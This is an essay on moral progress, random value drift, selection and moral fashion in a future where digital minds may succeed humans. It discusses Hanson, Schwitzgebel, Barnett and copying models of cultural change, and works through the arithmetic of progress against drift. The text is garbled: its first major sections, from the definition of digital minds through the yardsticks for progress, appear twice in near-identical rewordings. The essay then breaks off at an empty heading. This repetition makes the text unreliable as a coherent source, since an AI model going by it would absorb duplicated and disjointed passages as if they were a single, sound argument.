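# Moral progress and value drift in a future of digital minds

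## What progress, drift and selection mean, and the argument for hope

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It could be a brain emulation, which is a software copy of a particular human brain, or a trained AI system, whose abilities and habits come from data and feedback. Nobody has yet built an emulation of a human brain. An emulation would start with the values of the person it copies, while a trained system starts with whatever values its training produced. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* applies it only to systems for which there is enough evidence that they matter morally for their own sake to warrant some consideration. The broad sense is more useful for asking who will shape the future, because a system could run firms and governments whether or not it matters morally.

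If digital minds come to make up most of the population and hold most of the power, as humans do now, they will be humanity's successors. This could happen without a war. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and will have reason to keep copying it as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run. Wages would then fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on, so digital minds would outcompete human workers. They would also soon outnumber humans, because their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. An owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature copy of the newest version, while a human baby takes nine months to arrive.

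Humans could also hand power over to AI systems. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports doing so, provided that the systems have first proved themselves on smaller decisions. He thinks ordinary political rights might be enough, because digital minds that could vote would outnumber human voters. Matthew Barnett, an essayist who co-founded an AI start-up, expects AI systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with humans. He would grant them some control of the future, as he would grant it to children who do not share all his values. In *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few*, he calls human extinction a devastating tragedy but denies that it would end all value, because a civilisation of AIs could carry on. The worth of that civilisation would depend a good deal on its members' values, which will probably change,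 as human values have.

### Four sources of change

Suppose the share of adults in some country who approve of smacking children falls from 80 to 30 percent over sixty years. At least four explanations would fit these invented figures.

People may have turned against smacking children because of studies that followed families for years and found that smacked children behaved no better for it. Or a father may have noticed that he would call it assault if his employer smacked him. Both would be examples of moral learning, which is change in moral views caused by evidence and arguments that bear on whether the views are right.

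Perhaps life changed, and nobody learned anything of the sort. Families grew richer, parents had fewer children and more time to reason with each one, and employers began to pay for initiative more than for obedience, so smacking no longer suited the way people lived. Such a response to changed circumstances is easy to mistake for learning, because people who have changed their minds can usually find a reason afterwards. *Predicting Future Morality* gives the example of the sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill, which may be such a response. A speaker in the dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) says that the rich gave up ornate clothes after the Industrial Revolution because the middle class could now afford them, not because anyone had discovered that plain clothes were correct.

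Selection is change that occurs because the holders of some values survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. It could produce the same figures even if no parent changed their mind. If couples who disapproved of smacking had more children, or passed their opinion on more reliably, disapproval would spread as the older generation died. Selection can also act on whole cultures or firms. The values it favours are adaptive, meaning good at surviving and spreading, but not necessarily morally good.

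The change could also have been chance. Perhaps a few popular authors on child care happened to dislike smacking, their readers copied them, and the readers' friends copied the readers. If other authors had been popular, approval of smacking might have risen. This is random drift, which is change with no tendency towards better or more successful values.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to compare what we would expect to see under each. If changed circumstances had lowered approval of smacking, it should return if the country became poor again and families large, while people who rejected smacking because of the evidence would have some reason to hold out. If the change was drift, a similar country next door is as likely to have moved the other way. Under selection, some lineages grow relative to others while their members mostly keep the opinions they had. Real cases will be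 mixtures, and one cause can strengthen another, as when a rich society pays for studies that then change minds. But the proportions matter a great deal for any forecast, because moral learning is the only one of these causes with a built-in connection to getting things right. Wealth, selection or luck may also lead to better views, but only where the better view happens to be convenient, associated with having more children, or fashionable.

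### Hanson's "cultural drift"

The word "drift" has another use in this debate, which causes a lot of confusion. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the world's cultures now change their norms faster than they did centuries ago, differ less from each other and face much weaker selection. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning that shared norms change without selection to check them, so a culture moves away from what helps it survive. He sees falling fertility as the main symptom.

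Random drift is a claim about what causes a change, whereas cultural drift is a judgment about where the change leads, which Hanson bases on survival. Cultural drift can still have a direction. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, he describes moral change as a random walk whose average step need not be zero, so it can move mostly one way for a long time. He suspects that fashion causes most of this change, because people gain status by starting moral trends or joining them early. He also grants that some changes are old evolved responses to conditions such as crowding, disease and death rates.

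A change could come from wealth, activists or even a sound argument and still be cultural drift if it left a culture less able to sustain itself. For example, most people in rich countries would see moral progress in a norm that frees women to choose a career over a large family. If that norm also helps shrink the population below what the culture needs to last, it is drift by Hanson's standard. Both descriptions can be true, so calling the norm drift in his sense doesn't imply that it was arbitrary or mistaken.

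### Why progress needs a yardstick

Moral progress is change towards better moral views or conduct, and "better" needs a standard. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel 2025) uses a simple model to show why looking at history can't replace that standard. In the model, a culture's values consist of twenty-six settings, A to Z, each between −1 and +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Random Walk Theory, the settings shift at random and people endorse whatever they have ended up with. On the Arc of History Theory, the settings tend slowly towards the best values. On either theory, people who hold the views of their own time will find earlier views less correct. Schwitzgebel's imagined sceptic considers this close to true by definition. Subhan, a character in a dialogue that *Whither Moral Progress?* discusses,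 likewise argues that if you measure progress by the difference from your current state, a random walk will look like inevitable progress.

Simple arithmetic makes the illusion precise. Suppose one of the settings takes an independent random step each generation, with an average of zero and a typical size (root mean square) of *s*. Over *n* generations, the typical size of the total change is *s*√*n*. If *s* is 0.1, an invented figure, and we ignore the limits at −1 and +1, the typical gap between past and present values was 0.5 twenty-five generations ago, 0.2 four generations ago and 0.1 one generation ago. To someone who judges only by present values, past societies seem to have moved steadily closer to the right answer. But the formula also applies to the future, and the typical gap twenty-five generations from now is again 0.5. The same person will therefore see long progress in the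 past and a long decline in the future, even if values change only at random.

Writers on the subject use three yardsticks for moral progress.

Moral truth is the most ambitious standard of progress. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and antirealism is the view that there are none. If everyone came to approve of slavery, a realist would say that everyone was wrong. For a realist, progress is movement towards the truth, but nobody has a direct way to check which moral beliefs are true. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, tries to argue for realism from history. He reasons that if humans have some access to moral truths, the beliefs of different societies should slowly converge, and he thinks they have been doing so for centuries. His argument has to rest on how consistent and widespread the trend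 is, because calling it an improvement at the outset would assume the standard he is trying to establish.

An antirealist can still believe in progress by asking what people would endorse on reflection, after learning the relevant facts, weighing the arguments and removing inconsistencies from their values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, his account of Hanson's public debates on AI, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased an exchange about this between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thought that the average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after a period of shock, would come to endorse most modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson replied with a list of things they would hate: we have abandoned their gods, we talk back to elders and authorities, and we put romance above devotion to family. Mowshowitz answered that much of this had been practical, and that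 a Greek who worshipped Apollo for the benefits would stop once he saw there were none. I think the exchange shows a weakness in this test of progress.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It could be a brain emulation, which is a software copy of a particular human brain, or a trained AI system, which gets its abilities and habits from data and feedback. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation would start with the values of the person it copies, while a trained system starts with whatever values its training produced. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* applies it only to systems for which there is enough evidence that they matter morally for their own sake to give them some consideration. The broad sense is more useful for asking who will shape the future, since a system could run firms and governments whether or not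 it matters morally.

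## What progress, drift and selection mean, and the argument for hope

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It could be a brain emulation, which is a software copy of a particular human brain, or a trained AI system, whose abilities and habits come from data and feedback. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation would start with the values of the person it copies, while a trained system starts with whatever values its training gave it. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* counts a system as a digital mind only if there is enough evidence that it matters morally for its own sake to warrant some consideration. The broad sense is more useful for asking who will shape the future, since a system could run firms and governments whether or not it matters morally.

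If digital minds come to make up most of the population and hold most of the power, they will be humanity's successors. This could happen without a war. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and will have reason to keep doing so as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run. Wages then fall towards the running costs of a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on, so digital minds outcompete human workers. Digital minds could also soon outnumber humans, because their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. An owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature copy of the newest edition, whereas human parents wait nine months for a baby.

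Humans could also hand power over. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports doing so, provided that the systems have first proved themselves on smaller decisions. The blogger thinks ordinary political rights might be enough to bring this about, because digital minds would be numerous enough to gain power once they had a say. Matthew Barnett, an essayist who co-founded an AI start-up, expects AI systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with humans. He would grant them some control of the future, as he would grant it to children who do not share all his values. In *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few* he calls human extinction a devastating tragedy, but denies that it would end all future value, because a civilisation of AIs could carry on. The worth of that civilisation would depend a good deal on its members'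 values, which will probably change, as human values have.

### Four sources of change

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of adults in some country who approve of smacking children falls from 80 to 30 percent over sixty years. At least four explanations would fit those figures.

Perhaps people turned against smacking children because they learned something. Researchers may have followed families for years and found that smacked children behaved no better for it, or a father may have noticed that he would call it assault if his employer smacked him. Moral learning is change that comes from evidence and arguments about whether a moral view is right, such as the study and the father's comparison.

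Perhaps smacking declined because it no longer suited the way people lived, and not because they had learned anything about it. Families grew richer. They also had fewer children, so parents had more time to reason with each one, and employers began to pay more for initiative than for obedience. Such a response to changed circumstances is easy to mistake for learning, because people who have changed their minds can usually find a reason afterwards. The sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill, the example in *Predicting Future Morality*, may be another case. A speaker in the dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) says that ornate clothes went out of style after the Industrial Revolution because the middle class could now afford them, not because anyone had discovered that plain clothes were correct.

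Selection could produce the same figures even if no parent changed their mind. If couples who disapproved of smacking had more children than other couples, or passed on their opinion more reliably, disapproval would spread as the older generation died. The same can happen with whole cultures or firms. Selection is change that occurs because the holders of some values survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. Values that succeed this way are adaptive, meaning good at surviving and spreading, but they are not necessarily morally good.

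Approval of smacking may instead have fallen by luck. Perhaps a few popular authors on child care happened to dislike it, their readers copied them, and the readers' friends copied the readers. If other authors had been popular, approval might have risen. This would be random drift, which is change with no tendency towards what is better or more successful.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what would reverse the change. If circumstances had lowered approval of smacking, it should return if the country became poor again and families large, while people who gave it up because of the evidence would have some reason to hold out. If the change was drift, a similar country next door is as likely to have moved the other way. Under selection, some lineages gain ground while their members mostly keep the opinions they had. Real cases will be mixtures, and the causes can reinforce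 each other, as when a rich society pays for studies that then change minds. But the proportions matter a great deal for any forecast, because only moral learning has a built-in connection to getting things right. Wealth, selection or luck may also lead to better views, but only where the better view happens to be convenient, held by people who have more children, or fashionable.

### Hanson's "cultural drift"

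The word "drift" has another meaning in this debate, which causes a lot of confusion. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the world's cultures now change their norms faster than they did centuries ago, differ less from each other and face much weaker selection. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that selection no longer checks, so a culture moves away from what helps it survive. He sees falling fertility as the main symptom.

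Random drift is defined by what causes a change, whereas Hanson identifies cultural drift by where the change leads, which he judges by survival. Cultural drift can still have a direction. In *Beware Moral Fashion* he describes moral change as a random walk whose average step need not be zero, so it can move mostly one way for a long time. He suspects that fashion causes most of this change, because people gain status by starting moral trends or joining them early. He also grants that some changes are old evolved responses to conditions such as crowding, disease and death rates.

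So a change can come from wealth, activists or even a sound argument and still be cultural drift, if it leaves a culture less able to sustain itself. For example, many people would see moral progress in a norm that frees women to choose a career over a large family. If that norm also helps shrink the population below what the culture needs to last, it is drift by Hanson's definition. Both descriptions can be true, since "drift" in his sense doesn't imply that the norm was arbitrary or mistaken.

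### Why progress needs a yardstick

Moral progress is change towards better moral views or conduct, and "better" needs a standard. History alone can't show progress without one, and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, gives a simple model that helps to explain why. Imagine that a culture's values consist of twenty-six settings, A to Z, each between −1 and +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Random Walk Theory, the settings shift at random and people endorse whatever they have ended up with. On the Arc of History Theory, the settings tend slowly towards the best values. On either theory, people who hold the views of their own time will find earlier views more mistaken. Schwitzgebel's imagined sceptic considers this close to true by definition. Subhan, a character in a dialogue that *Whither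 Moral Progress?* takes up, similarly complains that if you measure progress only by difference from your current state, a random walk will look like progress too.

Suppose one of the settings takes an independent random step each generation, with an average of zero and a typical size *s*. The typical difference (root mean square) between its value today and its value *n* generations ago is then *s*√*n*. With *s* = 0.1, an invented figure, and ignoring the limits at −1 and +1, the society of twenty-five generations ago was typically 0.5 away from the present one, that of four generations ago 0.2, and that of one generation ago 0.1. To someone who judges by present values alone, history therefore seems to close in on the right answer. The same formula applies to the future and puts the society twenty-five generations from now 0.5 away again, so the same person will see a long decline ahead,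 even if all the changes are random.

Moral progress is judged by three standards, the most ambitious of which is moral truth. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and antirealism denies this. If everyone on Earth came to approve of slavery, a realist would say that everyone was wrong. For a realist, progress is movement towards the truth, but nobody has a list of moral truths to check it against. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, tries to argue from history to realism. If humans have some access to moral truths, he reasons, the beliefs of different societies should slowly converge, and he thinks nearly all societies have been moving in the same direction for centuries. This argument has to rest on how consistent and widespread the trend is, because calling it an improvement at the outset would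 assume the standard Huemer is trying to establish.

An antirealist can still believe in moral progress if it is measured by what people would endorse on reflection, after learning the relevant facts, weighing the arguments and removing inconsistencies from their values. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased an exchange about this between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, his account of Hanson's debates on AI. Mowshowitz thought that the average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after a temporary shock, would come to endorse most modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson replied that they would dislike how we have abandoned their gods, talk back to authority and put romance above devotion to family. Mowshowitz answered that much of this had been practical, and that someone who worshipped Apollo for the benefits would not mind stopping once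 there were none. Whether ancient people would endorse modern attitudes depends on which of their values were means, which reflection may discard, and which were ends. People are often unsure about this for their own values, and it is even harder to judge for an ancient Egyptian's.

The remaining standard is our present values, and applying it requires no metaphysics and no guesses about idealised people. Bentham's Bulldog considers an environmentalist who wants forests preserved and does not much care whether some better moral theory ranks forests lower. She would count it as a loss if our successors reasoned their way out of caring about forests. By this standard, conduct can still improve, as when a society that already condemns cruelty stops practising it, but a change in basic values will nearly always count as a change for the worse.

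These standards can lead to different judgments of the same case. Suppose the successors come to regard deleting one copy among thousands as no worse than a night of dreamless sleep. Many people today would be appalled. They might or might not accept it if they understood how copying affects survival. A realist would add that all of them could be wrong.

### The argument for hope

The hopeful view of a future with digital successors comes down to this argument:

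1. Human values change anyway, with or without digital minds.
2. The change is mostly moral progress, and it comes about through evidence and arguments.
3. The successors start with values near ours and keep our ways of revising them.
4. So their future will be morally similar to ours or better.

Hanson, who is relaxed about digital minds, does not accept all of the case for hope. He holds that values have always changed and that AIs will inherit many of ours, but in Lantz's paraphrase he also calls argument a relatively weak source of changes in values.

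The claim that values change anyway would be false if the deepest ones stayed the same. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who debated Hanson, suggested that people change their minds about means while core values such as experiencing happiness persist. Hanson answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. The claim could also become false if somebody brought about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. Bentham's Bulldog finds that prospect terrifying and asks readers to imagine the ancient Egyptians imposing it on every later society. Even if the claim is true, it removes only the objection that digital minds' values would change, and gives no reason to expect the change to be good.

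That reason has to come from the claim about progress, which is that the change has been for the better and that evidence and arguments caused it. Huemer's list, which includes war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage, bears only on the first part. Hanson's rival explanation in *Testing Moral Progress* is that rising wealth changed people's values, and it could be correct even if every change on the list was an improvement. The hope would then depend on wealth continuing. If competition drives the wages of digital minds down to subsistence, the values that came with wealth might be lost. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers two grounds for optimism about where moral views will end up, moral progress to date and today's wide agreement on goods such as health and autonomy, and finds neither convincing.

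Among the successors, an emulation starts near human values because it copies a person, though that person may not be typical. The best argument that trained systems will also start near human values is Barnett's. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that developers will train AIs largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what has value, so even systems whose makers fail to align them will probably have preferences similar to human ones, if not exactly like them. He admits that a system could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. He also quotes an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks it is just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create as to the children we raise, and who can just as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe pursuing its analogue of profit.

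The successors must start with values close to ours and also keep revising them as humans do at their best. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favor of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. If so, successors could start with our values and understand our arguments, yet end up with values that no argument led them to. Some philosophers would reach the hopeful conclusion more directly. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses the view that an AI vastly more intelligent than humans must have morally adequate goals, perhaps because intelligence and the ability to reason morally depend on each other. On that view, the successors' starting values would hardly matter.

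Another problem with the conclusion that the future will be "morally similar to ours or better" is that a similar future and a better one could be very different. After a thousand years of successful moral learning, our successors' values could look as strange to us as ours would to a Spartan. Someone who judges by present values should hope that values stay similar, and will be disappointed by much of what a moral realist would count as success.

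## How values change at random

Values can change a great deal even when nobody has a reason to prefer the new ones. People pick up many of their values from others, and whom they copy is partly luck. Biologists had already worked out how chance changes how common a gene is, and researchers who study culture borrowed their mathematics.

### The copying model

Suppose a village has *N* people, each of whom either approves or disapproves of lending money at interest. In each generation, *N* new people replace the old ones, and each newcomer adopts the view of one person picked at random from the previous generation. Some people will have several imitators and others none. Nobody weighs the two views against each other, and neither view helps its holders live longer or win followers. Biologists call this the neutral model because the alternatives in it are equally good at spreading.

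If a share *p* of the village approves, each newcomer has probability *p* of approving. The number of approvers in the next generation therefore behaves like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. That number has mean *Np* and variance *Np*(1−*p*), so the share of approvers has mean *p* and variance *p*(1−*p*)/*N*. In an evenly split village of 1,000 people, the standard deviation is √(0.25/1,000), so approval typically shifts by about 1.6 percentage points in a generation, compared with about 16 points in a village of ten.

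These shifts accumulate because each generation copies the one before it and nothing pulls the village back. After 100 generations, the village of 1,000 will typically be about 15 points from where it started, nearly as far as the village of ten moves in one generation.

Eventually one of the views dies out, and the chance that a view takes over equals its present share. If thousands of villages all start with the same share *p* in favour of a view, the average across them stays at *p*, because copying leaves the share unchanged on average. Every village eventually becomes unanimous, so the average can stay at *p* only if a fraction *p* of the villages are unanimous in favour. A view held by 5 percent of people therefore has a one in twenty chance of displacing its rival, even though it has no advantage. The average time until one view dies out is proportional to the population size, *N*.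 From an even split, it is about 1.4*N* generations, which is 14 generations for ten people and 1,400 for a thousand.

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) also includes invention. With a small probability μ, a newcomer starts a new variant instead of copying someone. Most inventions soon vanish, but a few become popular by luck, and no variant stays dominant permanently. If the village produces one invention per generation on average (*N*μ = 1), two people picked at random will share a variant about a third of the time, or 1/(1+2*N*μ). Bentley et al. (2007) showed that copying with invention produces continual turnover at the top of popularity lists, and they found remarkably regular turnover in American charts of music, first names and dog breeds. So a steady replacement of old moral views by new ones is not, by itself, evidence that people are learning.

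Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change* that *N* in real cultures may have little to do with the number of people if some are much better connected than others. It also depends on how often people encounter a variant and how long they remember it. A nation in which everyone copies one of ten preachers would drift much like a village of ten people. A world run by millions of copies of a few AI models might also drift like a very small population.

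### Tests on names, pots and verbs

The neutral model predicts that a few variants will be thousands of times more popular than most of the others. A plot of how many variants reach each level of popularity, with logarithmic scales on both axes, should be nearly a straight line. Bentley and colleagues found such lines for first names, in a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, and for the decorative motifs on pots from a valley near Bonn that Neolithic farmers occupied for over 400 years. The census sample contained 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones, and from this ratio they used the model to predict that the slope for female names should be steeper by 0.13. Separate records of baby names gave a difference of 0.14. Patent citations fitted less well, perhaps because patent offices make applicants cite relevant inventions. Bentley and colleagues concluded that cultural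 and economic choices often reflect a "value-neutral" process.

That conclusion has not held up well for names and pots, because very different histories can produce the same pattern of popularity at a single moment. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that the popularity of first names in Norway matched the pattern expected from drift almost perfectly. But when they followed individual names over more than a century, the names rose and fell along smooth curves that chance could not explain. They propose that parents judge a name's popularity by the people around them, whose own parents chose their names 5 to 40 years earlier. Parents therefore keep choosing a name after it has become too common, and then it falls out of use. Surnames, which children inherit, behaved much as the drift model predicts.

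Records from other countries also contradict the neutral model. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) analysed the names of 245 million Americans. Names given to more than one baby in a hundred tended to decline by 1.6 percent a year, while names given to about one in 10,000 tended to grow by 1.4 percent. Names in France, Norway and the Netherlands showed similar patterns. Two members of the original 2004 team have since published evidence against random copying in their own examples. *Biases in cultural transmission shape the turnover of popular traits* (Acerbi and Bentley, 2014) found that random copying failed to match the turnover of American names in three of four data sets. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that it was "not an adequate description" of changes in early Neolithic pottery. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard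 and Alvergne, 2017), the pots came from the same collection as those in the 2004 study, which had not tested whether its fit was statistically sound.

Bentley and colleagues cautioned that even if the variants in circulation all spread equally well, others might fail immediately. Parents could be indifferent between Emma and Anna and still refuse to call a child Seventeen. Similarly, a society could drift among many moral codes that all allow people to trust their neighbours, but be unable to drift into one that permits murder.

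The evidence for drift is better in language. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) took 36 English verbs with two past tenses, such as "spilt" and "spilled", and traced both forms through American texts from 1810 to 2009. For each verb, they tested whether drift, meaning random copying, could have produced the changes. They found selection for six verbs, and estimated that about 30 percent of those findings would be false alarms. Drift alone could explain the changes in most of the others. It was also stronger for rarer verbs, since speakers have fewer examples to copy. If values behave the same way, drift should most affect views on questions that seldom come up.

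Failing to rule out drift is weak evidence that drift was the cause, however, because a short or noisy record can easily hide a real bias. When Guerrero Montero and colleagues reanalysed the same verbs with a more accurate approximation, they identified ten as most likely to be under selection. Only three of these, "light", "wake" and "smell", were among the original six. For most of the verbs, they still found it hard to rule out drift. They also report that the first analysis had estimated *N* at roughly 80 to 22,500, far below the number of American English speakers.

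Newberry and colleagues also found a case in which a chance change may have led to a more systematic one. English speakers once said "Say they?" and "They say not", where we now say "Do they say?" and "They don't say". In questions, the rise of "do" was consistent with drift, but in negative statements and commands it was too fast for drift to explain. Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency. Values could change in this way too. Suppose a society came by luck to treat dogs as members of the family, and people then argued that pigs deserve the same. Their argument might be good even though it started from an accident.

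The same study shows that drift can easily look purposeful. When Newberry and colleagues grouped data from a simulated random history into a few long periods, the data formed the smooth S-shaped curve that linguists often take as evidence of a force behind a change. Polls taken once a decade could make a random change in moral opinion look just as orderly.

Unlike most values, verbs and names provoke hardly any argument. These studies show that luck can change a culture and that its effects are hard to recognise, but they do not show how much moral change is due to luck.

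### Moral fashion

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that drift should now be weaker than ever because the population is larger than ever. Hanson replied that most cultural drift "isn't statistical fluctuations" and pointed to his account of moral fashion. This is a good reply, because random changes average out in a large population only if people copy others more or less independently. If millions of people follow the same few trendsetters, their values shift together and can drift as far as a village's would.

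In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson explains that being early to a trend brings status because it shows that someone is clever, well informed and influential, whether the trend is a lasting improvement or a passing fashion. People drop a fashion once enough low-status people have taken it up. A new fashion can spread this way without being better than the old one, as long as it is not clearly worse.

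People also like to think that they are backing an improvement and not just a fashion, and this is easiest to believe when nobody can prove otherwise. Hanson therefore expects more fashion where people disagree about how to judge. There is little fashion in screws, because engineers mostly agree on what makes a good one, and accountants don't change the definition of profit to follow current taste. Clothes, furniture, music and politics have plenty of fashion, because many things count towards a good coat or a good policy and people disagree about how much each counts. Morality fits this description at least as well. As a remedy, Hanson suggests agreeing on a precise way to evaluate whole packages of morals and norms, which he admits is "a huge ask".

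Newberry and Plotkin measured fashion in the registrations of over 50 million purebred dogs in the United States between 1926 and 2005. Breeds went through booms and busts. A simulation produced similar cycles when each new breed was slightly more appealing than the last, with the advantage of novelty growing by about 1 percent a year. Earlier studies they cite found that buyers follow these trends regardless of the dogs' health or behaviour. That supports Hanson's claim that fashion can override practical concerns, at least when the harm falls on someone else.

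The essayist Paul Graham, whom Hanson quotes, thinks that there are moral fashions as arbitrary as those in clothes, and just as invisible to the people who follow them. Hanson reads Graham as treating these fashions as noise around a fixed point, so that each period distorts a few of its morals and later periods distort others. If so, we could correct our own mistakes by finding the views on which we differ most from other periods and replacing them with an average. Hanson thinks that morals wander without obvious limits, in which case an average over past centuries would only reflect the values people used to hold.

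Hanson's reason is that clothes have to stay fairly comfortable and affordable, whereas little now constrains morals. He argues that famine, disease and war used to weed out cultures with harmful norms but now do so less. He offers no measurements of moral views to support this. In the data on names and dogs, fashion does have limits, because common variants tend to lose popularity to rare ones. This finding may not extend to morals. Parents may like a name because few other children have it, while someone with unusual moral views may lose friends over them. Moral views could therefore keep spreading long after a name would have become too common.

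One of Hanson's readers objected that moral change looks less like a random walk than "a walk in a particular direction", roughly towards utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Hanson's kind of random walk can have a direction, but he would then need to explain why fashion, which rewards novelty of any kind, keeps favouring the same one. However, it takes a long record to tell a direction from luck. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation a moral view takes a random step of typical size 0.1 and also moves 0.02 in a constant direction. It would take 100 generations for the total constant movement to become twice as large as the typical total random movement. Changes in the same direction on many separate issues would be more convincing evidence, unless the same trendsetters caused all of them.

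### When progress outruns drift

Someone who hopes for moral progress can accept that values also drift, as long as progress outweighs drift. Whether it does depends on how fast each occurs and on what we count as a good outcome.

Suppose that each of a society's *d* independent values takes a random step of typical size *s* in every period. Each value then typically moves *s*√*t* in *t* periods, as the settings do in Schwitzgebel's model, so by Pythagoras's theorem the typical distance across all of them is *s*√(*dt*). Suppose also that evidence and arguments move the society in a good direction by *m* per period, or *mt* in *t* periods. Drift covers more distance than progress at first, because a square root grows quickly when *t* is small. The two distances are equal when *mt* = *s*√(*dt*), which gives *t* = *ds*²/*m*², and after that progress is larger.

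In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 values, each takes a random step of 0.1 per period, and progress covers 0.05 per period. After 100 periods, drift has covered a distance of 10 and progress 5. Both reach 20 after 400 periods, and after 1,600 progress has covered 80 and drift 40. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, 400 periods is 10,000 years. But progress in this example is very weak: spread evenly over the 100 values, it moves each by 0.005 per period, a twentieth of the random step, and it still eventually overtakes drift. Doubling the speed of progress cuts the time it needs to catch up to a quarter.

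The copying model can give the size of the random steps. If a value is −1 when everyone rejects a view and +1 when everyone accepts it, steps of 0.1 correspond to an *N* of 100 in an evenly split population. If *N* were 1,000, the wait would fall from 400 periods to 40. If *N* were ten, most views would end up accepted or rejected by everyone through chance within a few dozen generations, long before such slow progress could make much difference.

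But the simple formula cannot hold for long on a scale from −1 to +1. It implies that the typical value moves by 2 over 400 periods, which is the whole width of the scale. We therefore need to ask what happens when drift has limits.

If Graham is right and values fluctuate around a central point, the effect of progress exceeds that of random change much sooner. Suppose each value moves a tenth of the way back to its centre every period, in addition to its random step. Its typical distance from the centre then levels off at about 0.23, or 2.3 across all 100 values. If progress moves the centres by 0.05 per period, they will have moved more than that distance after 46 periods.

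Fixed limits restrict progress as well as drift. Suppose that values can range only from −1 to +1, and that +1 is best for every value. Random steps scatter the values across the range while progress pushes them towards +1. In the long run, the time that a value spends near a point *x* is roughly proportional to e^(2*ux*/*s*²), where *u* is the progress per value. With *u* = 0.005 and *s* = 0.1, this is e^*x*, so a value spends about seven times as long near the best setting as near the worst. The average setting is only about +0.3, and it stays there however long the society waits. Raising it requires faster progress or smaller random steps. For example, progress five times as fast would raise it to about +0.8.

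The formula for the 400 periods also counts all random movement equally, even movement that makes the society neither better nor worse. If goods can make up for each other, so that a loss of honesty matters less when kindness grows, then only movement along the good direction counts. Random movement along any one direction is typically *s*√*t*, however many values there are, so progress overtakes it after *s*²/*m*² periods. With the numbers above, and ignoring the limits, that takes four periods instead of 400.

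The outlook is much worse if a good future needs every value to be right. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, discusses an argument of this kind, called value fragility. According to the argument, extremely good ways of organising matter are an astronomically small fraction of all possible ways, so a civilisation with great technological power could miss nearly all the value through one mistake. For example, a universe arranged for the benefit of biological humans alone would be very different from one that also served digital minds. If each of 100 values independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, all of them will be right about 37 percent of the time. If the chance for each is 95 percent, this falls to 0.6 percent. If drift has no limits, waiting makes things worse. After 1,600 periods in the earlier example, progress has covered twice as much distance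 as drift, but the typical value is still 4 units from where progress alone would have put it.

According to the draft, we could also ignore the possibility that values end up random if random values were as likely to lead to a good outcome as to an equally bad one, because the good and bad possibilities would cancel out. But many moral theories hold that there are more ways for the world to be bad than good, or that bad things count for more, and on those theories drift is a loss on average.

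We could still expect a civilisation to hit a tiny target if we had good evidence that something was steering it there. The draft compares this to a shuffled pack of cards, where any particular order is extremely unlikely beforehand, but we can be confident of the order once we have seen the cards. Random drift doesn't steer a civilisation towards good values, so if value really is fragile, a good future depends on people being able to notice when a value has gone wrong and correct it.

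## Whether arguments and evidence change moral views

A society can correct a mistaken value only if somebody notices the mistake and convinces other people. Hanson doubts that arguments contribute much to this, because he thinks people mostly go along with changes in their world. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Mowshowitz replies that arguments do change his own views. Many people would say the same about themselves, but they may be wrong. Someone who gives up meat after reading a philosopher can't easily tell whether the cause was the argument, a new vegetarian girlfriend, or the low price of lentils.

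### What experiments find

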